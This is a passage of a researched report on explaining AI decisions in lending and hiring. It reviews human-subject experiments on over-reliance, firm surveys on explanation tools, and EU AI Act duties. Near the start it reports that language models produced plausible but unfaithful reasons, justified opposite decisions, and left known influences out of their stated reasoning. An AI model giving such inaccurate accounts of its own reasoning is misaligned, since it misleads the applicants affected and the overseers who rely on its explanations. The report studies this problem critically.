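Suppose first that a conventional model scores the applicant and a language model only writes the letter. If the language model is given only her file and the word "refused", it has no access to the reasons for the decision and can only produce plausible ones. Veldanda's experiment shows how easily it would do so. For one of the measures, the same models also had to justify the opposite decision in the same case, and they did.

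The law requires the bank to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so a letter of this kind would not meet the standard, however sensible its reasons were. The bank could calculate an explanation from the scoring model, for example that the applicant would have got the loan if monthly repayments had been €150 lower, and use the language model only to word it. Someone would have to check that the language model had not added other reasons. The letter's faithfulness would then depend on the calculation, which has all the difficulties of post-hoc methods for scoring models.

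A case is harder to judge when the language model itself reads the file and its recommendation decides the outcome. Its stated reasoning is evidence, because the text may have helped to produce the recommendation. But in Young's tests the reasoning failed to acknowledge a known influence in between 10 and 60 percent of cases, depending on the model, and a bank cannot tell from a letter whether this has happened. The bank may not even have the reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies offer their customers, in May 2026 OpenAI supplied only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic offered full or summarised text but left it out by default for some models. A bank that rents a model in this way cannot inspect the model's internal activity either.

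The bank can still test the reasons. If the reason given is a fixed-term contract, the bank can change the contract to a permanent one and rerun the file to see whether the recommendation changes. It can do the same with details not in the letter, such as her name and postcode. It should run each version several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same file. A letter that passed these checks would be much better supported than an untested one. But it would still only describe how the model responded to a few changes, and a court might want to know more about the principles behind those responses.

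A bank could avoid much of the problem by giving the language model a smaller task. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a computer program, which ordinary software then runs. The program's steps are therefore the ones that produce the answer, though the method does not suit open-ended judgements. In lending, the model could read the employer's letter and enter "contract ends in four months" on a form. The bank could then use a published points table to make the decision and explain every point. The language model might still misread the letter, but the applicant would see the entry and could correct it.

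## Experiments on people who are given explanations

Even an accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a task, show some of them only an AI system's recommendation and others the recommendation with an explanation, and compare how well they do. The task may be to judge a single output, notice discrimination, find a fault in a model or decide whether a refusal was fair. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with another.

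### How researchers measure over-reliance

A clerk who follows a wrong recommendation relies too much on the system, and one who rejects a right recommendation relies on it too little. A common measure is

over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing each of 100 loans and is right on 80 of them. A clerk follows 60 of the 80 right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong recommendation also gives the right decision, because there are only two options, so she gets 70 decisions right (60 plus 10). The bank then adds explanations that make the model more convincing. She now follows 68 of the right recommendations and 14 of the wrong ones, and gets 74 decisions right (68 plus 6). Her accuracy has improved even though her over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations she follows, has risen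 from 50 to 70 percent.

This happened only because the model was usually right. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, a the increase in how often she follows right ones, and b the increase in how often she follows wrong ones. Then

change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

For the clerk, this is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.20, a gain of 4 percentage points. If the model were right only 60 percent of the time, the same change in her behaviour would lower her accuracy by 2 points. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether explanations helped people to think or merely persuaded them to agree.

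*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people more likely to follow the advice will also make them more accurate.

A clerk may also agree with a wrong recommendation because she would have made the same mistake alone. Researchers can allow for this by revealing information in stages. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers showed participants the prediction and the explanation at separate stages, which let them measure the effect of each. They found that the value of each depended on the task.

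### Judging a single output

The early experiments gave little support to the idea that people who understand a model will use it better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The models worked identically, but participants saw either a few inputs or many, and only some could see the model's workings. Those who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at following them when that would have helped. People who could see the workings were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

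A bank that follows Rudin's advice and uses a readable model therefore cannot assume that its clerks will catch more errors.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) objected that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI was more accurate than both the people and the best human-AI team, so that people did best by agreeing with it. They therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants, on three datasets, including product reviews and law school admission questions. People working with the AI did better than either alone. Explanations did not add to this gain, but made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

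Doctors and nurses have much more knowledge to check a machine against. In a randomised trial led by Sarah Jabbour, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0 percent. Some then received only a model's predictions, while others also received images highlighting what the model had relied on. Each clinician saw predictions from both ordinary and deliberately biased models.

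| What the clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlighted images showed that the models were looking at irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw these images still did much worse than they had on their own.

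*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the best summary of more recent work. This meta-analysis pools the results of 33 studies in which people chose between two answers. Each result is given as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If clerks' accuracy typically varied by 12 percentage points, a difference of 0.5 would be a gap of 6 points.

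| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without the studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

The first row covers about 4,600 participants and the second about 7,700. People clearly did better with AI and explanations than with no help, but nearly all the improvement came from the AI rather than the explanations. For the clerks, the explanations would add about 1 percentage point, or a little over half a point counting only the best-run studies. The effect was much larger, at 0.28, in studies at high risk of bias, such as those that did not show that people had been assigned to groups at random.

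The type of explanation did not clearly matter, because the differences between types were well within what chance could produce. Feature attribution had a small positive effect (0.11), examples of similar cases had a smaller and uncertain one (0.07), and counterfactuals had none (−0.02).

Specialists do not seem to benefit much more. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw an AI prediction. It was 88.5 percent when they also saw a map of the pixels behind the prediction, but this further gain was not significant. In a wider review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in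 2.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who read explanations written by a language model relied more on the AI's predictions but did not become more accurate. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. More persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and more variable. A bank that used a language model to turn SHAP shares into fluent paragraphs for its clerks might therefore slow their decisions without reducing their mistakes.

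### Noticing discrimination

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on human overseers to prevent harm, including discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

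The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. One group decided without AI advice. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The screen used LIME to show how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. With the generic AI, a man might get two plus signs for his gender and a woman two minus signs. The researchers had told the group with the generic AI that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

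The professionals were at least as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women, although the professionals followed neither system closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time.

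Both AI groups saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations helped or hurt. It does show that a clear display of discrimination, with a warning, was not enough to stop it. One reason may be that most participants would have earned more by following either AI completely. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab hopes that the findings will inform standards for applying the AI Act.

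People may also prefer not to see an explanation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes research by Alex Chan on loan allocation, in which people were glad to use an AI's predictions but were less eager to see explanations when profit conflicted with fairness.

When the explanation leaves out the discrimination, people are even less likely to notice it. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was 93.7 percent accurate, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8 percent accurate.

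Eighty-three online participants each judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had built it. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all this plus charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

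| Measure | Least information | Most information |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 69.5% (with the middle group) | 82.6% |
| Over-reliance | 75.3% (with the middle group) | 89.3% |
| Trust score | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| Rating of racial fairness, out of 7 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. No participant fully worked out what the model was doing. Ratings for gender bias and bias in general did not differ significantly between the groups.

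The experiment did not include an honest explanation, which would have shown race and gender as the only reasons. It is therefore evidence against padding explanations with irrelevant detail, but it does not show how people would react to an honest one. The supermarket chain could similarly send the man who scored 41 five pages of accurate facts about its tool and omit the reason for his score.

An explanation aimed directly at discrimination had better results in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026). Participants (48, judging by the reported statistics) made parole decisions alone, with AI, and with AI plus information about its fairness. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 60.2, 59.4 and 59.8 percent respectively. But the fairness information narrowed the gaps between races and between sexes in accuracy, in how often participants denied parole,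 and in how often they denied it wrongly. These results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants' decisions to deny parole also became more accurate, although the explanations had specifically discussed this measure.

These explanations showed how a system treats different groups, which nobody can see in a single case and which a list of the factors behind one prediction usually does not reveal. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that such lists changed how fair people thought an AI was, and that these perceptions were related to how often people followed its recommendations. The lists did not help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

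### Finding faults in a model

Unlike the clerk, the bank's engineer wants to know whether the whole model has learned something false, and she can examine many explanations before deciding. Researchers test explanations for this purpose by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the explanations reveal it.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tested whether explanations could reveal four kinds of fault in image classifiers: a misleading cue in the training pictures, wrong labels on training examples, scrambled parameters, and test pictures unlike those used in training. Feature attributions could reveal a misleading background, but they did not conclusively identify the wrongly labelled examples. Some methods produced much the same picture after the researchers scrambled part of the network, so those methods could not reveal that fault.

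The paper also reports a study in which 54 people tried to recognise defective models from attributions. They mostly failed, and relied on whether the predictions looked right. This is a sensible way to judge a model that makes obvious mistakes, but it does not work for one that gets the right answers for a bad reason, which is when an engineer most needs an explanation.

The 2020 tests also assumed that the person looking for a misleading cue already knew what it was. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues dropped this assumption. Explanations had often worked for cues that people suspected, but they worked poorly for unexpected ones, especially hard-to-see ones such as a blurred background. If the engineer suspects that the loan model relies on postcodes, she can look for postcodes in the attributions. The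 form that staff filled in only for customers in arrears is harder to find, because she has to notice it among all the other inputs and wonder why it matters.

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) examined models that detect hate speech. It measured how much each prediction relied on words that name a social group, and compared this with how unfairly the model treated that text. Some explanation methods were good at picking out unfair predictions, including occlusion, which removes a word and measures how the prediction changes. In a small study, signals of this reliance helped people audit the model for fairness.

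The methods that worked best for this purpose were not simply the most faithful ones. An explanation can be useful if it signals a problem without showing the cause, as long as someone, such as an engineer, then investigates.

### Understanding and contesting a decision

Experiments on people affected by decisions mostly measure how they feel about those decisions. In one experiment, 267 people considered loan decisions. Explanations improved their view of how well the process informed them, and a chance to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that adding human oversight affected either view. On this evidence, an explanation does not substitute for an appeal, because each addresses a different concern.

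*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, by Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, reports three earlier studies of whether people saw algorithmic decisions about matters such as loans and insurance as just, and to what degree. The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several styles, while those who saw only one reacted more to the situation than to the form of the explanation. A refused applicant normally gets one letter, so a bank that chooses a style by asking people to compare drafts may overestimate how much the style will matter to applicants.

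People seem to like counterfactuals. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 participants, none of them clinicians, received one of three types of explanation. Those who received counterfactual images reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than those who received LIME or another attribution method. Yet counterfactuals did not improve accuracy in Haag's meta-analysis. Both results can hold, because people can feel that they understand a system and still be no better at spotting its mistakes. The Court of Justice suggested a counterfactual for CK so that she could contest a decision, but neither the experiment nor the meta-analysis tested whether counterfactuals help people do that.

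If explanations can raise trust without improving judgement, a company might get the same benefit from an explanation with no content. Correll and colleagues cite earlier research showing that "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information, can still persuade. In their own experiment, irrelevant charts raised the trust score by half, but no group received a true explanation, so the experiment does not show that an empty explanation raises trust as much as a true one. In any case, higher trust would be a poor measure of whether the right to an explanation is working. CK had good reason to distrust a letter that praised her credit standing after a refusal, and a more soothing letter would have served her worse.

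None of these experiments recorded whether applicants who received explanations won more appeals. To test directly whether explanations help people contest decisions, researchers could put an error in some applicants' files, such as a missing digit in a salary, and count how many applicants find it with each type of letter. For now, the claim that explanations help rests more on legal and philosophical argument than on experiments.

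### When explanations help

Explanations did help people in some experiments, although the averages hide this. Haag thinks that the results depend on how well an explanation suits the task. He cites an experiment with medical images in which people who were told why a model had made a prediction performed better, and with less effort, than people who were given fuller accounts of how it worked. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites another in which explanations of causes helped participants recognise when an AI was unreliable. Together with the parole experiment, these cases suggest that an explanation helps most when it is short and gives the reader something she can use to question the output.

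A loan clerk may also need practice with a model's explanations. If she never learns which loans went bad, she cannot tell whether to trust the model's reasons. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 told participants the correct answers in some conditions. Only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time, and none compared people who got this feedback with people who did not. Most experiments therefore tested explanations on people who had little chance to learn how to use them.

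Repeated use may not be enough, however. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even though they used it repeatedly and received an explanation of how it worked. The researchers argue that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. The bank could run such a test by adding known errors to the clerks' work and counting how many they catch with and without explanations.

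### From online studies to real offices

The evidence comes largely from short tasks with little at stake. Correll and colleagues paid online participants $15 an hour to judge eight candidates they would never meet. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did similar work in real life, but they made only 12 choices and earned about €5 each. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a study of how stakes affect reliance on AI, cites a paper that found, according to its title, that fewer than 1 percent of papers on explainable AI test explainability with people. Only 8 studies in the review of medical imaging, about 16 percent, were at low risk of bias.

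It is hard to say in which direction using online volunteers distorts the results. A loan officer who has to answer for bad loans may read explanations more carefully than a volunteer does, but she may also be short of time and have a manager who questions her whenever she overrides the model. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) found that ten sonographers varied a good deal in how they responded to explanations, so an average from any group may be a poor guide to a particular office.

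Haag's meta-analysis covers only choices between two answers, so it excludes tasks such as ranking 3,000 CVs or setting an interest rate. It measures accuracy but not time, confidence or long-term learning. Most of the studies used post-hoc explanations, so they provide little evidence of how clerks would do with a readable points table. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments remain some of the best evidence on that question.

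## Interviews and surveys on how companies use explanation tools

To find out whether clerks at real banks ever see explanations, researchers have interviewed people who build and use models, and financial supervisors have sent questionnaires to the firms they oversee. Experiments can't show this, although they can measure how an explanation changes a clerk's decisions.

### Who saw the explanations in 2019

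Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation tools, led the interviews with roughly twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use such tools. The other thirty or so people worked at about twenty organisations, half of them businesses and half universities or non-profits. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI.

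The data scientists without explanation tools mostly wanted help with debugging. One wondered whether a model with 60 inputs would do as well with five. Some also wanted to give customers reasons for underwriting decisions or to answer complaints.

Feature attribution was the most common method among organisations that already used explanations, usually with Shapley values, on which SHAP is based. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples.

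| What the model did | Type of explanation | Who used the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Assessed insurance risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Found malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Distributed cash | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Detected smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Judged the sentiment of online posts | Feature attribution | Engineers who test quality |
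| Assessed access to Medicare, a US public health insurance scheme | Counterfactual | Engineers |
| Detected objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Engineers who test quality |

Engineers used the explanations in five of the eight cases, and staff who worked with the model's output used them in the other three. The last column lists no borrowers, policyholders or Medicare applicants. The eight cases are a selection, but Bhatt and colleagues found the same pattern across their interviews.

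One company, identified only as Organisation A, helped lenders explain their credit models. A lender's data scientists trained a model until it was accurate enough. The lender's risk analysts then read the Shapley explanations to see whether the model relied on the same features a person would. Loan officers also had access to the explanations. Customer support staff could use them to tell a customer, for example, that age accounted for 55 percent of a decision, but customers did not yet see the explanations directly.

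Such a percentage is less informative to a customer than it seems. As the example of the two banks showed, two models can produce identical SHAP shares for her and still produce different results if she loses her job.

### Why explanations stayed inside the company

Engineers mainly used explanations to check a model against their own expectations or a specialist's. A mismatch often meant that the model had learned a coincidental pattern in its data. An explanation that reveals such a pattern is valuable to an engineer but awkward to show a customer, and some organisations had specialists check explanations before users saw them.

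Organisations also faced technical obstacles. Some explanations took too long to calculate, counterfactuals could describe people who could not exist, and an explanation might let an outsider work out private data from the model. One organisation wanted to show drivers how an insurer had priced people like them, by finding the past drivers who had most influenced each prediction. The calculation was too slow, and when it did finish, the results were mostly very unusual drivers who had influenced everybody's price, so a typical driver could not use them to see how similar people had been priced.

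Many organisations had also not worked out why they wanted explanations. One research scientist said that explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and some organisations came to treat it as a formality. This supports Krishnan's complaint that people ask for interpretability without naming the problem it should solve. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-day follow-up workshop that brought together companies, academics, lawyers and policymakers because these groups had rarely discussed what explanations were for.

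### Whether later studies agree

The 2019 interviews took place before the CJEU's judgments on credit scores and before companies began using large language models widely. Most of the organisations interviewed had joined a body devoted to good practice, so they were unusually interested in the subject. If even these organisations seldom gave explanations to the people affected, other companies probably did so no more often.

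Later studies mostly agree. In interviews for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), experts said developers used explanations to check whether a model was plausible, and many doubted that explanations were a good way to win users' trust. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) concludes from surveys that explanations clearly suit developers but may not suit end users, who can't see inside ordinary software either and may not care whether it contains AI.

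That argument works better for someone using a photo app than for someone the software has turned down. A refused loan applicant can want a reason without knowing that the bank uses AI. The later studies also used different questions and participants, so they can't show whether the share of explanations that reach customers has grown since 2019.

### Misplaced trust and conflicting explanations

Engineers may be the main users of these tools, but Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists often trusted them too much and misused them. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, cites this finding.

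*Explainability for Embedding AI* suggests one way this could happen. Judging by their answers, its more experienced participants may have used explanations to confirm suspicions they already had. This reading is tentative, partly because many participants had little experience, but it fits Adebayo's finding that explanations worked poorly for detecting misleading cues that nobody suspected.

The tools can also contradict each other, as Bordt and colleagues found when they compared four of them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what they counted as a disagreement between explanations, and used the answers to develop ways of measuring it. 84 percent of the interviewees had run into such disagreements in their daily work.

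Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners had no established test for deciding which explanation to believe, and called for one. The experts interviewed in 2024 had the same difficulty. They used many methods for different purposes, and no clear way to compare them emerged from the interviews.

Without a test, people may judge explanations by whether they look right. Organisation A preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME gave explanations that did not match human intuition. A better reason would have been that LIME's results depend on random samples and can change from one run to the next. Choosing a method because its explanations seem sensible favours plausibility over faithfulness. If the loan model does rely on the form that staff filled in only for customers in arrears, the surprising explanation is correct, and an engineer who picks methods this way will discard it.

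*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) is based on interviews with people in industry and universities who work on language-processing software. They wanted explanations to be faithful and simple above all, and 73 percent reported low satisfaction with the methods they were using. They also found it hard to judge whether an explanation was any good.

### Explanations between colleagues

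For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Sungsoo Ray Hong and colleagues held 22 interviews with practitioners in companies about how they worked together to plan, build and use models. Making a model interpretable often meant that people in different roles compared their ideas of how it worked, to build trust in one another as well as in the model.

At the bank, the engineer might use a chart to show a credit officer that the model gives little weight to income. The officer might reply that this makes sense for salaried staff but not for the self-employed, whose declared income changes from year to year. The engineer could then check how the model treats self-employed applicants. Even an incomplete chart would be useful here because the engineer and the officer know different things and can discuss it, whereas an applicant who gets the same chart in a letter has nobody to discuss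 it with.

People in the same organisation may mean different things by an explanation. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* cites a study by Cools based on 22 interviews at the BBC, mostly with technical staff. The broadcaster's policies included transparency and explainability, but teams interpreted and applied them differently. The ECB found similar disagreement between banks.

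Explaining a model to outsiders takes different skills from explaining it to colleagues. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports an experiment in which developers designed explanations for the users of AI systems, such as one that diagnoses diabetic eye disease. Most were good at producing technical explanations with standard software. But they did not consider the perspective of a nurse or a patient, and the intended readers would not have understood most of the explanations. When the researchers enforced a written policy on explanations, developers complied with it somewhat better, but their explanations hardly improved.

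The developers' work included student projects, and experienced designers might do better. Most real projects, however, have no specialist in designing explanations for users. The AI Act requires providers to write comprehensible instructions. If a provider leaves this to its engineers, they may cover every legally required item and still produce a text that a recruiter can't use. Nannini worried that companies would deliberately offer token explanations, but the experiment suggests that well-meaning companies may do so too.

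Developers could ask users what explanations they want, though apparently few studies have compared the two groups' wishes for real products. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025) set out to compare them among software providers and dairy farmers. It cites Preece and colleagues, who observed that users care more about what a system does and whether anyone has validated it, while developers care more about how it is built.

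### How many firms use explanation methods

Interviews with fifty people can describe how they work, but not how common a practice is. The best figures on that come from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), received answers from 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. Three quarters already used AI. Of those, 81 percent (about 70 firms) used some method of explanation, and over half used three or more. The most popular methods were general rankings of feature importance (72 percent) and SHAP (64 percent). Boosted trees, the type of model in the loan example, were by far the most common, at 32 percent of all AI systems.

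Feature attribution had therefore become routine in this sector, though the 81 percent counts firms, not systems. The large UK banks typically had 39 AI systems each, and a bank that ran SHAP on one system would count the same as a bank that explained all 39. The percentage also does not distinguish explanations for engineers from those for customers. Singh and colleagues report that most banks in the ECB's workshops used explanation tools to monitor how their models performed, and that some brought in outside experts to calculate how much each input contributed.

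A firm can also use an explanation tool without understanding the model. In the British survey, 46 percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34 percent claimed complete understanding. The admissions of partial understanding are more credible, because firms have a strong incentive to appear competent to their own regulators. Self-reports are generally fairly reliable on matters a firm can look up, such as which software it uses or who is in charge, but much less reliable on understanding, since people who misread a tool will not know it.

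The regulators published the next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms answered and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The regulators warned that differences in who took part and what the survey covered limit direct comparisons with earlier years.

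| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that answered | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| High-impact systems from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |
| Systems using foundation models (2024) or generative AI (2026) | 17% | 56% |

The categories in the last row differ slightly, but both consist largely of systems such as language models, and the increase is too large to come from the change of wording alone. SHAP suits a table of applicants' details far better than free text. The 2024 figures on explanation methods may therefore describe a shrinking share of the AI systems these firms use.

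Consultancies and software vendors publish larger surveys, but these surveys are poorer evidence. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports a survey of 300 executives in 31 countries, carried out by the research firm FT Longitude and sponsored by SAS and Microsoft. Both sponsors sell AI products to banks, so they gain if readers conclude that banks are moving quickly or need help with governance. We also learn little about practice from the headline figure, because executives who would "consider" a less transparent system may never buy one. Official surveys are biased too, since firms want to please their supervisors, but a supervisor can inspect a firm whose answers look doubtful.

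### Models that firms buy from others

Firms report knowing much less about AI systems they buy than about those they build. In the 2026 British survey, 77 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of systems they had developed themselves, but only 24 percent did for systems from outside suppliers (Wraight 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). For suppliers' systems, 81 percent relied on contracts and the supplier's assurances. These last two figures total more than 100 percent, so a few firms must have had both deep knowledge and assurances.

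Thirty-four percent of respondents said lack of transparency was a major constraint on buying AI, and 54 percent reported difficulty applying their usual model checks to a supplier's model. These checks normally require documents or tests that only the supplier can provide.

The supermarket chain with its CV-screening tool is probably in the same position. In the 2024 survey, 65 percent of human resources systems were bought in, the highest share of any business area. The figure comes from financial firms, but there is no obvious reason why a supermarket chain would be better than a bank at writing recruitment software.

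European insurers also rely heavily on outside providers, either buying finished products or building on models that others have trained, according to the *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority. The survey covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two thirds already used generative AI, though most were still trying it out.

A firm that understands a model it has bought may no longer understand it after the supplier changes it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that suppliers change their systems, often at short notice, and that firms have little control over this. For example, a bank might test the explanations for a supplier's scoring model in March, and the supplier might update the model in April. A customer refused in May is entitled to an explanation of the procedure that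 the bank actually applied to her data, but the bank has only tested the explanations for the earlier version.

Firms can try to solve such problems in the contract, for example by requiring notice of changes. Participants at the Bank of England's (2026) round tables with firms said that negotiations were slow because AI suppliers varied in how well they knew the rules for financial firms.

Vendors also have reasons to say little. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examined the fact sheets that AI vendors fill in for the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that share information about the AI they buy. The study drew on completed sheets, a workshop and 20 hours of interviews with vendors and agencies (between 13 and 20 interviews, at 60 to 90 minutes each). Vendors worried about the risks of disclosure and used the sheets to signal that they were credible. Vendors and agencies also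 expected different things from the exchange.

A vendor with both motives will tend to include what makes its product look good and omit what a competitor or critic could use. The interviews give buyers reason to expect this, but the sample is too small to show how often it happens. Deployers are in a stronger position than the agencies were because the AI Act makes instructions for use compulsory, but they cannot check those instructions against the technical file.

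### Preparing for the AI Act

In 2025, eight of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops had already assessed whether their AI systems complied with the Act. According to the ECB, these assessments typically relied on the developers' own judgement or checked whether the bank's policies covered the Act's requirements. Developers can explain how a model works, but the experiment with nurses' and patients' explanations suggests that they are poorly placed to judge whether a clerk will understand its output.

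Having an AI policy does not prove what a firm does in practice either. In the British survey of 2026, 94 percent of firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported monitoring their systems continuously or reviewing them periodically.

Responsibility for AI is usually divided within firms. In the 2024 survey, 72 percent of firms that used or planned to use AI held executives accountable for it, 64 percent named developers and data scientists, and 57 percent named the business staff who used it. Most firms named at least three people or bodies. When a refused customer asks for an explanation, the person who answers may therefore not be the person who can check it. At Organisation A's clients, customer support could pass on the Shapley figures, but data scientists had trained the model and risk analysts had reviewed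 it. An error in the explanation might go unnoticed unless support staff could send doubtful cases back to the data scientists or risk analysts.

*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) describes the real case closest to the CV tool. It traces how information about a recruitment system passes from its provider to an employer. The provider, which had already classified the system as high-risk, gave the researchers extensive documentation and a demonstration. The researchers also interviewed two of the provider's representatives and two of the employer's staff. The system evaluated free text, which raised particular concern about bias against some groups.

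The case shows that a provider can do much of this work long before the December 2027 deadline. It is weaker evidence of what a recruiter would learn from the instructions, because the two employees knew the tool from applying for jobs elsewhere. A provider that takes part in such a study is also probably more open than most.

*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) asked a wider set of questions, including who is responsible for following new guidance and how changes in the law reach the engineers who write a system's requirements. It interviewed ten people, mainly in Germany, only five of whom worked in industry. The interviews were partly a test of the researchers' own proposal to use AI agents to check compliance. Five practitioners are too few to show how well prepared German companies are, though they can point out problems that a researcher had not thought of.

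Small firms are likely to find the Act hardest. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for companies, considers the Act manageable but advises firms to clarify their role under it and, where appropriate, get professional advice, especially on high-risk systems. That advice costs more per system for a firm with three systems than for a large bank that can use it for dozens. In the British survey of 2026, the ten firms with the most AI systems had 43 percent of the total, while almost half of the firms had ten or fewer.

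The simplified form for technical documentation will save the CV tool's maker some paperwork, but the firm still has to explain to recruiters what a score of 41 means. Few small software firms employ anyone to check whether recruiters understand the explanation.

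## Case reports of debugging with transparency tools

Engineers say they use explanation tools mostly for debugging, but interviews and surveys can't show whether the tools find real faults. Case reports are better evidence because each follows one fault from the first sign of trouble to the repair, if there was one.

### The debugging routine

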